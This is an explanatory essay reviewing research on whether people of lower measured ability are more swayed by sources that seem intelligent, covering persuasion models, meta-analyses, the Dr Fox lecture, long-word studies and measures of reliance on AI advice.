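# Are less intelligent people more persuaded by those who seem intelligent, and what does this mean for trust in AI systems?

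## What exactly is being asked?

People often hear claims they cannot check, and they can judge the speaker instead of the argument, by how clever, confident or learned the speaker seems. Psychologists have studied this shortcut for decades in research on persuasion and advice-taking, and more recently researchers have studied it with AI systems as the advisers. The question is whether people of lower measured intelligence use the shortcut more than others do, and whether the same is true when the adviser is an AI system, whose answers sound authoritative whether right or wrong.

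Suppose a savings fund loses 50% of its value in one year and gains 50% in the next. Ruth and Daniel each put in £10,000 at the start, and they ask the same adviser how much they have now. He tells them they are back where they began, because the loss and the gain cancel out. Ruth does the arithmetic and sees that he is wrong, because £10,000 falls to £5,000 and a 50% gain then brings it only to £7,500. Daniel does not see how to check the answer, but he notices that the adviser is quick, confident and familiar with the financial terms, so he believes him.

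Ruth could have caught the mistake for several reasons. She may have reasoned it out, never having met such a problem before. Psychologists call the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. It is one part of cognitive ability, which here means whatever intelligence tests measure, and "less intelligent" means only scoring lower on those tests. Or Ruth may be a retired bookkeeper who has seen this trap many times. She would then be relying on domain knowledge, which is what a person knows about a subject, regardless of general ability. Domain knowledge can matter more than intelligence. *Mathematical expertise*, a study of how mathematicians remember and create, summarises earlier research on experts as giving intelligence an important but secondary role beside specialised knowledge. Or she may like puzzles, and have stayed with this one after Daniel gave up. Psychologists call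 the disposition to enjoy and seek out effortful thinking need for cognition.

Many persuasion studies measure need for cognition, a person's willingness to think, but not ability, and the two are only weakly related. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled the available studies in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* and found a correlation of 0.19 between need for cognition and fluid intelligence, so differences in one account for under 4% of the differences in the other. *Yes, I Can*, a study of need for cognition and self-confidence, describes people low in need for cognition as more likely to trust a source's status than to scrutinise the information. This may or may not also be true of people low in ability.

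According to *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, intelligence test scores predict education and performance at work, and people keep much the same rank order over long periods, although no single test captures all of intelligence and culture affects the results. Haier (2014) stresses in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that an IQ point is not a unit like an inch, so a score of 120 does not mean a fifth more intelligence than a score of 100. A person's score can also change with the choice of subtests, a problem that *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* examines, and no score shows what Daniel knows about savings funds.

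Persuasion is a change of view after hearing a case for it, and Daniel did hear a case, of a sort. Conformity is a change of view after learning what others think, with no arguments given. Daniel would have been conforming if he had heard only that most other savers in the fund believed they had broken even, and had gone along with them. Deference is adopting a view because of who holds it, without judging the reasons, and Daniel was moved by the adviser himself. Persuasion and deference can overlap, since a listener may hear an argument and then go by the speaker anyway, and an observer who sees only Daniel's final answer cannot tell which happened. An experimenter can learn more by keeping the message the same and changing only the speaker's apparent intelligence, meaning how intelligent or expert the speaker seems, rightly or wrongly. If listeners' answers then change, the message cannot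 be the cause.

### Three claims in one formula

It is tempting to say that Daniel went along because he is less able than Ruth and the adviser seemed clever. That runs together three claims: that lower ability makes people easier to influence, that seeming intelligent makes a speaker more influential, and that seeming intelligent makes more difference to people of lower ability. A single formula keeps them apart:

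influence = a + b1(ability) + b2(apparent intelligence) + b3(ability × apparent intelligence)

Here a is a starting level. If less able people are easier to influence, b1 is negative. If speakers who seem intelligent have more influence, b2 is positive. The interaction coefficient, b3, measures how the effect of apparent intelligence changes as the listener's ability rises. The answer to the title question is yes only if b3 is negative.

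Some invented figures show how this works. Each percentage is how often listeners who at first disagree with a speaker switch to the speaker's answer.

| Listeners | Plain speaker | Clever-sounding speaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: low ability | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Case A: high ability | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Case B: low ability | 42.5% | 57.5% | 15 points |
| Case B: high ability | 22.5% | 37.5% | 15 points |

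In case A, low-ability listeners switch 50% of the time and high-ability listeners 30%, averaged over both speakers, so the main effect of ability is 20 points. Averaged over both groups of listeners, the plain speaker persuades 32.5% of them and the clever-sounding speaker 47.5%, so the main effect of sounding clever is 15 points. Sounding clever gains the speaker 20 points with low-ability listeners and 10 points with high-ability listeners. The interaction is the difference between those two gains, which is 10 points.

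In case B those averages are all the same. Less able listeners still switch 20 points more, and the clever-sounding speaker still does 15 points better. But sounding clever now helps equally with everyone, so b3 is zero. Someone who knew only the averages could not distinguish the two cases, so even strong evidence for b1 or b2 does not determine b3.

A large body of evidence has this limitation. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This is good evidence that impressions of an adviser matter (b2), but the analysis did not include cognitive ability as a predictor, so the result has no bearing on b3.

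The coefficients for ability and speaker are also easy to misread, because they depend on how the variables are scored. If low ability and the plain speaker are scored 0, and high ability and the clever-sounding speaker 1, Case A gives a = 40, b1 = −15, b2 = 20 and b3 = −10. Here b1 is −15, not the main effect of −20, because it measures the effect of ability only with the plain speaker. Wurm and Reitan (2025), in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses*, show that researchers regularly mistake such coefficients for main effects, even in textbooks. If the scores are −½ and +½ instead, b1 and b2 become the main effects, −20 and 15, while b3 stays at −10.

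b3 can change with the scale used to measure influence. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, illustrate this with a simulated mentoring scheme meant to stop employees quitting. It cut quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The reduction was far larger for on-site staff in percentage points, but far larger for remote staff as a proportion of those who would have quit. The same issue arises in Case A. Going from 40% to 60% multiplies switching by 1.5, and going from 25% to 35% multiplies it by 1.4, so an interaction that looked substantial in percentage points nearly disappears as a ratio. Percentage points seem the natural choice for measuring how many extra people a clever-sounding speaker wins over, but a study should explain its choice of scale.

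Limits at the ends of a scale cause a similar problem. If low-ability listeners already switch 90% of the time for a plain speaker, a clever-sounding one can add at most 10 points, so sounding clever may appear to have less effect on them than on high-ability listeners even if they are more susceptible to it. Rohrer and Arslan also point out that detecting an effect that is weaker in one group, but not reversed, takes surprisingly large samples. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and any interaction it does find may be noise.

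### How researchers measure influence

Most experiments on advice share a design. The participant answers alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then answers again.

When participants choose between set answers, the usual measure is the switch rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people's reliance on AI advice, computes it as the number of times a participant switched to the adviser's answer, divided by the number of times the two initially disagreed. A participant who disagrees with the adviser on 10 questions out of 30, and switches on 4 of them, has a switch rate of 40%. Counting all final agreement would give 24 out of 30, or 80%, but the participant already agreed with the adviser on 20 of those questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same restriction in formally defining reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer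 given that it differs from the person's own.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who first estimates a flight distance at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The estimate moved halfway across the 100 km gap between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

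The average across the datasets of Bailey and colleagues was 0.39. Such averages need some caution because researchers typically enter a zero when someone moves away from the advice, which pushes the mean up. A mean can also hide a mixture of responses, which the psychologists Soll and Larrick noticed, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. An average of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half ignore the adviser and half copy him. This difference matters here because only the people who copy the adviser are fully deferring to him.

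### Influence and error

A high value on either measure is not in itself a mistake. Suppose the adviser gets nine in ten questions about savings right, and Daniel on his own gets five. If Daniel always takes the adviser's word, he will be wrong about this fund but right far more often than if he trusted himself. Ruth presumably defers too when she sees a doctor. Deference describes why someone holds a view, and that view may be true or false.

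An adviser may be no better informed than the person asking. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice in a way that allows for this. Even then, ignoring the advice is usually wasteful. When two people are equally accurate and make their errors independently, combining their estimates partly cancels the errors. A sensible weight on the advice is then about 0.5, and higher if the adviser is more accurate.

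Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested people against that standard. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's estimate and stated confidence, and then revised their answer. In the first experiment, they gave advice an average weight of 0.36 across seven advisers who were, on average, as accurate as they were. With an adviser set to be 20 points more accurate than they were, participants improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They also gave extra weight to advisers who expressed more confidence on average, including those who were not right more often. Those advisers were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poor match for how often they were correct. People can therefore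 give good advice too little weight and also be swayed by unjustified confidence, and the average weight they give to advice doesn't show either error.

Identifying errors requires knowing when the adviser was wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right and better than one's own judgement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both by separating the disagreements in which the adviser was right from those in which it was wrong. In the earlier example, a participant switched in 4 of 10 disagreements. If the adviser was right in 7 of the 10, and 3 of the 4 switches were to right answers, the participant followed 1 of 3 wrong answers and rejected 4 of 7 right ones. If only 1 switch was to a right answer, the participant followed all 3 wrong answers and rejected 6 of 7 right ones. The switch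 rate is 40% in both cases, but the second result is much worse.

People can make more correct decisions without getting better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants given only an AI system's advice responded appropriately, following it when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong, in 61.8% of trials. With a more detailed breakdown and explanations, the figure rose to 66.9%. Those participants were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed the system more often. Because the system was right 75% of the time, following it in every trial would have scored 75%.

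For their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore excluded studies that recorded only agreement or switching. They name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as one cause of overreliance. Overreliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still use it to save time.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a conversation often has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that an answer may be partly right. If Daniel asked a chatbot about his fund, it might give him the correct balance, a faulty explanation and a sensible suggestion about fees, and he might accept two of the three. It is not obvious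 how a switch rate or a weight of advice would record that.

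## Are less intelligent people easier to persuade?

Introductory psychology courses teach that less intelligent people are easier to persuade than more intelligent people. OpenStax's *Attitudes and Persuasion*, a chapter in a free college textbook, states this as fact and cites one publication, a 1992 review by Rhodes and Wood. Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion*, a page for a similar course, repeats the claim and adds that the reason is probably that less intelligent people are less able to evaluate arguments critically, but it cites no study for this explanation.

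A listener needs ability to find the fault in an argument, but also needs some ability to follow it. Someone who gets lost early in an argument will not be persuaded by the points that come later.

### McGuire's two steps

The social psychologist William McGuire put both requirements into a model in the late 1960s. A message changes a person's mind only if the person takes it in, which McGuire called reception, and then accepts it, which he called yielding:

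influence = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Each P is a probability, and the second applies only to people who have received the message. McGuire thought that ability increases reception, because more able people understand more of what they hear, but reduces yielding, because they also think of more objections.

Say an adviser wants savers to move their money into a new fund. He can show them how two sets of fees compound over thirty years, or just say that the new fund grew faster last year. The figures below are invented.

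| Message | Lower ability | Middle ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee calculation (complex) | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 |
| Last year's growth (simple) | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 |

The fee calculation persuades the middle group most. The lower group would accept the argument readily, but six in ten of them don't take it in, while the higher group understands it but mostly finds objections. Nearly everyone takes in the simple claim, so the groups differ only in how readily they accept it, and the lower group is persuaded most. The textbook statement that less intelligent people are easier to persuade is therefore true for the simple claim. For the fee calculation, it is barely true when we compare the lower group with the higher one (32% against 28.5%), and false when we compare the lower group with the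 middle one.

Both rows assume that the argument has faults that an able listener can find. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, point out that highly intelligent people might be persuaded more than others when the argument is strong and hard to counter. Suppose the fee calculation is sound, and 80% of the people who follow it accept it, whatever their ability. The three groups are then persuaded 32%, 56% and 76% of the time, so persuasion rises with ability, the opposite of the textbook statement. Chaiken (1980) cited a 1976 study by Eagly and Warren as evidence that understanding a message well often helps to change people's opinions.

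Depending on what a researcher assumes about reception and yielding, the model can explain persuasion that falls with intelligence, rises with it, or peaks in the middle. This flexibility is a weakness, because a researcher who measures only the final change of opinion can always make the model fit afterwards. Testing it properly requires measuring reception separately, for instance with a comprehension quiz, and predicting in advance which messages will be hard to follow.

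It is also unclear whether ability itself lowers yielding. The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people reject an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to see the conflict (quoted in Nai, Schemeil and Valli, 2023). He thus attributed resistance to knowledge, while McGuire attributed it to ability. Ruth, if she is the retired bookkeeper, might reject the adviser's case because she has seen such funds before, while an equally clever person who had never owned one might accept it. Able people tend to know more about many subjects, so in a study that measures only ability, an effect of knowledge may look like an effect of ability.

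### The 1992 review

Rhodes and Wood statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, analyzing persuasion and conformity studies separately. They reported differences as d, the average influence on higher-ability people minus the average influence on lower-ability people, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). Higher-ability people were influenced less, with a d of −0.28 across seven persuasion studies and −0.75 across three conformity studies.

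Suppose influence follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups. Then the d of −0.28 in the persuasion studies means that if one higher-ability and one lower-ability person were chosen at random, the higher-ability person would be the less influenced of the two about 58% of the time. With no relationship, the figure would be 50%. For conformity it is about 70%. If the persuasion estimate is right, lower-ability people do tend to be easier to persuade, but this tendency is a poor guide to whether a particular person will give way to a particular argument.

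The results of the persuasion studies also varied more than chance would explain. Q, a standard measure of this variation, was 50.25. If all seven studies had been estimating the same effect and differed only by chance, Q would have been about 6, one less than the number of studies. Chance would not explain about 88% of the variation, or (50.25 − 6) / 50.25. The average of −0.28 therefore combines situations in which ability mattered to quite different degrees. A confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) around that average would be too narrow if it assumed one common effect, and a new study with a different message could easily fall outside it.

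McGuire's model would explain this disagreement if some of the studies used hard messages and others used easy ones, but seven studies are too few to find out. Researchers have hardly tested the model's most distinctive prediction, that people of middling ability are the most easily persuaded. Detecting a peak in the middle requires at least three levels of ability, because comparing a higher half with a lower half gives only a single difference. Only one experiment in the review could test for a curve.

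The larger figure for conformity also fits the model. Participants in a conformity experiment hear no arguments, so they have little to understand. Reception should be high for everybody, which leaves only the differences in yielding, as with the simple message in the table. But three studies are too few for a firm comparison, and there is another explanation. People who do badly at a type of problem have better reason to go along with the majority, just as Daniel has good reason to follow an adviser who is usually right. This is true even if the experimenter has arranged for the majority to be wrong, because participants can't know that.

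Briñol and Petty discuss a similar claim, that women are easier to influence than men. Early research tended to support it, but the difference shrank or vanished when researchers accounted for factors such as the investigator's sex. Men could be easier to influence on topics that women knew more about or felt more strongly about. Nobody has tested the claim about intelligence nearly as closely, and all the studies of it in the review date from 1992 or earlier, before most people had used the internet. Briñol and Petty's own examples, one of intelligence helping persuasion and one of intelligence hindering it, are from 1951 and 1955.

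They also suggest that an intelligent person might resist a message without weighing it, because he thinks he is probably cleverer than the speaker and so has no need to change his view. They note that nobody had studied this explicitly. If this happens, it affects how to read the whole literature, because some of intelligent people's resistance would come from judging the speaker less intelligent than themselves, and they would resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

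Rhodes and Wood did not code how intelligent the source seemed in each study, so we can't tell from their review whether less intelligent people are more persuaded by sources who seem intelligent. Their result is evidence only about b1, the effect of ability on influence.

### Statements with nothing in them

"Pseudo-profound bullshit" is the technical term for sentences that sound deep but mean nothing. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) gives the example "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." Research on such sentences took off in 2015, when the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues generated them from random buzzwords and found that some people consistently rated them as profound. Researchers usually measure this tendency with the Bullshit Receptivity Scale, on which people rate how profound a list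 of such statements is.

These ratings measure yielding almost on its own, because the statements have no content to receive. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, pooled 46 experiments and found that people who rated the statements as more profound tended to score lower on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability, as we would expect if ability helps people see through an empty message. According to Dolan, the experiments came from 26 articles and covered more than 13,600 people, so this is a far larger body of evidence than the ten studies of 1992.

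The strongest link was with cognitive reflection, the capacity to override a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known test item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents. Finding it takes a little arithmetic and a willingness to doubt one's first thought, so the test measures both ability and disposition, and critics have complained that it overlaps with numeracy. The links with verbal intelligence and arithmetic, which are closer to what intelligence tests measure, were somewhat weaker.

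It is less clear that the scale measures gullibility. People who found the empty statements profound also tended to find motivational quotes and even mundane statements profound, and Dolan describes the link with motivational quotes as one of the most robust in the analysis. Some of these people may just be generous raters. Someone who gives four out of five to a random string of buzzwords and two to a sensible remark makes a worse mistake than someone who gives four to both, but they get the same receptivity score. A profundity rating also doesn't measure a change of view. Participants were not asked to give up an opinion, and the sentences had no identified speaker, so the research supports the narrower claim that less able people are on average more impressed by impressive-sounding language. That is relevant to advisers who use a lot of such language, but it doesn't show how much more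 it would sway Daniel than Ruth on a question they already had a view on.

### Corrections

In two experiments with 355 and 725 participants, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) found that people with lower fluid intelligence yielded less to corrections (*Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*). This suggests that less intelligent people don't yield more to every kind of message.

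The study used a fictitious project at an Estonian technology company whose employees could set their own working hours. The researchers chose this topic because few people would have strong opinions or much knowledge about it. One group of participants read a news article that described the project as a failure that lost money because employees worked late and inefficiently. They rated their attitude to such schemes on a seven-point scale, then took a ten-question test of logical deduction that measured fluid intelligence. Next they read a message from an invented fact-checking site, according to which the article was careless and the losses came from expired supply contracts. Then they rated their attitude again. A control group read a neutral article and no correction.

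The correction reduced the gap in attitude between the misinformed group and the control group from 0.54 standard deviations to 0.23 in the first experiment, and from 0.35 to 0.13 in the second. People with higher deduction scores changed their attitudes more in response to it. In the second experiment, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.17 standard deviations more change among those who had read the correction, but almost no extra change in the control group, so the result was not simply that higher scorers' attitudes change more in general. Need for cognition had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed.

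An earlier experiment by De keersmaecker and Roets (2017), summarised by Hutmacher and colleagues, had a similar result. Participants read a description of a young woman that included a false statement about her stealing drugs, and then learned that the statement was false. People who scored higher on an intelligence test returned to the view they would have held without the statement, but it still affected the judgements of people who scored lower. The test measured vocabulary, so it reflected stored knowledge more than fluid intelligence.

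The effect in the Estonian study is small, and the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups in how much ability mattered was not statistically significant by the conventional threshold (p = 0.064), even though the researchers had already dropped a stricter threshold they had committed to in advance. In the second experiment, it was significant (p = 0.022). A further analysis considered only people's views after the correction, not their views before it, and found that ability made no detectable difference to the remaining gap in either experiment. Part of the larger change among abler participants could therefore be due to where they started. The false article may have influenced them more, so they had further to come back. That would still mean they were more easily persuaded by both the article and the correction,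 which is hard to reconcile with the textbook.

Eyewitness studies test how people respond to a false message rather than to a correction. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, later receive a false detail about it, and then say what they remember. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, a systematic review, identified 23 measures of cognitive ability in such studies and reported that the vast majority of findings linked higher ability to less susceptibility. The exception was verbal intelligence, for which some studies found a small link and others found none. There are few studies, and they define the misinformation effect in different ways. A false memory also differs somewhat from a change of opinion, because the witness may never notice that anyone has tried to influence them.

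Together with the work on corrections, though, the eyewitness results suggest that more intelligent people are harder to persuade of a falsehood but somewhat easier to persuade with a sound correction. Experiments that used only misleading messages would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about intelligence and persuasion from experiments that used only corrections. This may partly explain why the results of Rhodes and Wood's seven persuasion studies differed.

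### Unwelcome evidence

A well-known line of research casts doubt on even that description, suggesting that able people may use their ability to reject evidence they dislike. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with a problem about data. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version with invented figures. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose less often where there was gun control, in 75% of cities compared with 84%. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 concludes instead that gun control increases crime.

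Kahan and colleagues gave some participants a problem of this type about a skin treatment and others the same problem about gun control, and varied which answer was correct. On the skin treatment, people who scored higher on numeracy, the ability to use quantitative information, did much better. On gun control, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most polarised. The proposed explanation was that a numerate opponent of gun control who glances at the figures above sees the answer he wants and stops, while a numerate supporter dislikes the apparent answer and does the division. Less numerate people can't do the division, whichever answer they want.

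If this result were general, it would complicate any claim that ability improves people's response to evidence. It became very influential, but it has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's answers, but did not find a stronger bias among the more numerate. Kahan objected, in correspondence reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and political views, and that it was misleading to call the study a failed replication when the designs differed. That is a fair point about a single small study. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, then tested 746 people on a version about immigration. They reproduced some of the pattern, but they also did not find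 greater polarisation among the highly numerate.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to answer Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, twice as many as in the original study, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each participant took a nine-question numeracy test and solved a problem on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people also answered correctly more often, and their advantage was practically identical whether the correct answer suited their politics or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110).

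On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was in the opposite direction. Political fit made a difference of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, although the gap between those figures could be chance. Of the ten earlier attempts by other teams that Stagnaro and colleagues count, one reproduced the original finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results. The balance of evidence is now clearly against the idea that numerate people are especially good at resisting unwelcome data. On average, they have the same political bias as everyone else but read the figures better. But reading a table correctly is only the first of McGuire's steps. A person can work out what the figures imply and still keep their opinion about gun control, and these experiments did not measure whether opinions changed.

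### The order of the arguments

In *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2016) measured people's opinions on compulsory voting and genetic engineering before and after they read arguments on both sides. The researchers varied which side came last. Readers with lower verbal ability, defined as vocabulary and reading comprehension together, moved more towards the side they had read last. Those with higher verbal ability formed the same opinions whichever order they read the arguments in.

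This differs from finding that one group is more persuadable overall. A less able reader would tend to lean towards whichever side of the compulsory voting debate they read last. This is probably because keeping the first set of arguments in mind and weighing it against the second is hard for someone who already finds the text difficult. The order of two arguments doesn't affect which is better, so greater ability here reduced the influence of something irrelevant. A speaker's apparent intelligence is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant, because it is sometimes a good clue to whether the speaker is right.

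## What makes a speaker seem intelligent, and how much does it persuade?

Daniel thought his adviser was clever because the adviser answered quickly, sounded sure and knew the financial terms. A certificate on the office wall might have had the same effect. Such a sign influences Daniel only if it makes the adviser seem intelligent and that impression changes Daniel's answer. Most experiments test only one of these steps. How much Daniel should rely on such a sign depends on how well it indicates real knowledge.

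### Credentials

In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four topics, including whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. The text was the same for everyone, but they attributed it either to a source the students trusted, such as a leading American physicist, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinion shifted towards the article in a net 23% of cases when students trusted the source, and in about 7% when they distrusted it. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

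The physicist and *Pravda* differ in honesty as well as expertise. A student in 1951 could have thought the newspaper's writers clever and still not believed them. Research on source credibility usually combines the two qualities, so it is only partly about apparent intelligence. Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of this research in 2004 and concluded that more credible sources generally persuade more, though the effect varies with the message and the audience. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to advisers described as better, is more relevant to apparent intelligence.

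A famous name makes a writer seem more intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, gave 39 Stanford students a paragraph by Descartes in either a plain or a more complex translation, and told only half of them who wrote it. On a seven-point scale, readers who knew the author rated his intelligence at 6.5 for the plain version and 5.6 for the complex one, while the others rated it at 4.7 and 4.0. On average, knowing the name raised the rating by about 1.7 points, and the plainer translation raised it by about 0.8. Readers were right to use the name, because Descartes had written the passage. But rating him as intelligent does not mean they accepted his argument.

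### Long words

Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford students, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took extracts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced every third one. Seventy-one students each read one extract and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original extracts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

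A thesaurus often supplies a slightly wrong word, so perhaps the students were marking down bad writing. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure. He took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced them with shorter ones, again mechanically. Readers rated the author of the simplified text as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26. He argues that people treat ease of reading as a sign of the writer's ability. Consistent with this, readers rated an essay's author at 4.04 when the font was hard to read, against 4.50 when it was ordinary. When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers seemed to overcorrect and rated the author higher than usual, though that experiment had only 27 participants.

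The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer calls the difference among the three versions in the first experiment significant at the 5% level, but his test statistic (F = 2.46) gives a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and ratings is significant at that level. On the usual two-sided test, the main results for the translations, the abstract and the font have p-values of about 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. The results all point the same way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set, but the size of the penalty is quite uncertain.

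Students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades, according to a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King that Oppenheimer cites. But using needlessly long words seems to backfire, at least with readers like Oppenheimer's participants, who he points out were well educated and probably understood the difficult words. He also tested only needless complexity, and only in writing. A specialist's term may be the most exact one available, and Daniel did not know his adviser's terms, so he could not tell whether the adviser needed them.

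### The Dr Fox lecture

In a famous 1973 experiment on articulate speech, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, named him Dr Myron L. Fox, and presented him as an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in medical education. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes his performance as warm, funny and polished, and his script as full of contradictions and irrelevant references. Three groups of psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and educational administrators rated the lecture favourably, and nobody recognised it as nonsense. Nine people said they had read Dr Fox's publications, according to *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014).

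The study had no control group. Its questions were favourably worded and allowed only yes-or-no answers, and people tend to say yes on questionnaires. Presumably few of the listeners knew much game theory. Every group heard both the grand introduction and the lively delivery, so the researchers couldn't tell which had impressed people.

Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad tested these objections in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), using the original film. They reversed the wording of the questions, offered six-point scales, warned some students about the tendency to agree, and showed the lecture to a class that had studied game theory. They also dropped the introduction of Dr Fox as a world expert. The ratings stayed favourable throughout, so the lecturer hadn't needed the impressive title to get them. But when Peer and Babad asked whether the students had learned anything, a question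 missing from the original questionnaire, almost all of them said no.

So the students enjoyed the lecture but were not fooled by it. The professionals in the 1973 study may have been fooled, but no one asked them that question. Neither study measured whether anyone came to believe a claim because Dr Fox had made it, so the lecture does not prove that a fluent speaker can persuade an audience of anything, though people often cite it as proof.

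Later experiments that varied the content as well as the delivery are more useful. Discover reprinted the abstract of one in which 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-question test on it. Students learned more from lectures with more content, and more from lively lectures than from flat ones. Their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was flat. Knight reports the same pattern of ratings from a 1976 experiment by Williams and Ware. Good delivery helped students learn, but it also made it harder for them to notice when a lecture had little content. A scripted performance is an extreme case, though, and unrehearsed speech may reveal more about a speaker's intelligence.

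### The confidence heuristic

Researchers have tested confidence more thoroughly than any other sign of intelligence. Following the more confident person, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic, can be sensible. Someone with better evidence feels more confident and shows it in what she says and how readily she says it. A listener who can't see her evidence can still hear how sure she is, and goes along with her. Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic as a mathematical model and showed that it leads people to good joint decisions when they have the same interests but different information.

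Most earlier experiments had tested only whether confidence persuades. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested the whole sequence from evidence to confidence to persuasion. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a criminal among nine photographs. Each had a computer-generated likeness of the culprit that the other could not see. On the key trials, one likeness was good and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then each chose a face.

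In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a poor likeness picked the culprit 7% of the time. Students with a poor likeness picked the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a partner with a good one. The discussion also slightly influenced people with a good likeness, who were right 73% of the time alone but 66% afterward.

It was safe to follow the more confident partner because of how the students were paid. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose differently. A student with a poor likeness who bluffed her partner into choosing the wrong face would halve her own earnings as well as his. She had a financial reason to sound unsure when she was unsure, so he could trust her confidence. Pulford and colleagues give the contrasting example of a used-car dealer, who profits from sounding certain that a car will last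 five more years. His customer has good reason to ignore his tone, and so does Daniel if his adviser earns a commission on the fund.

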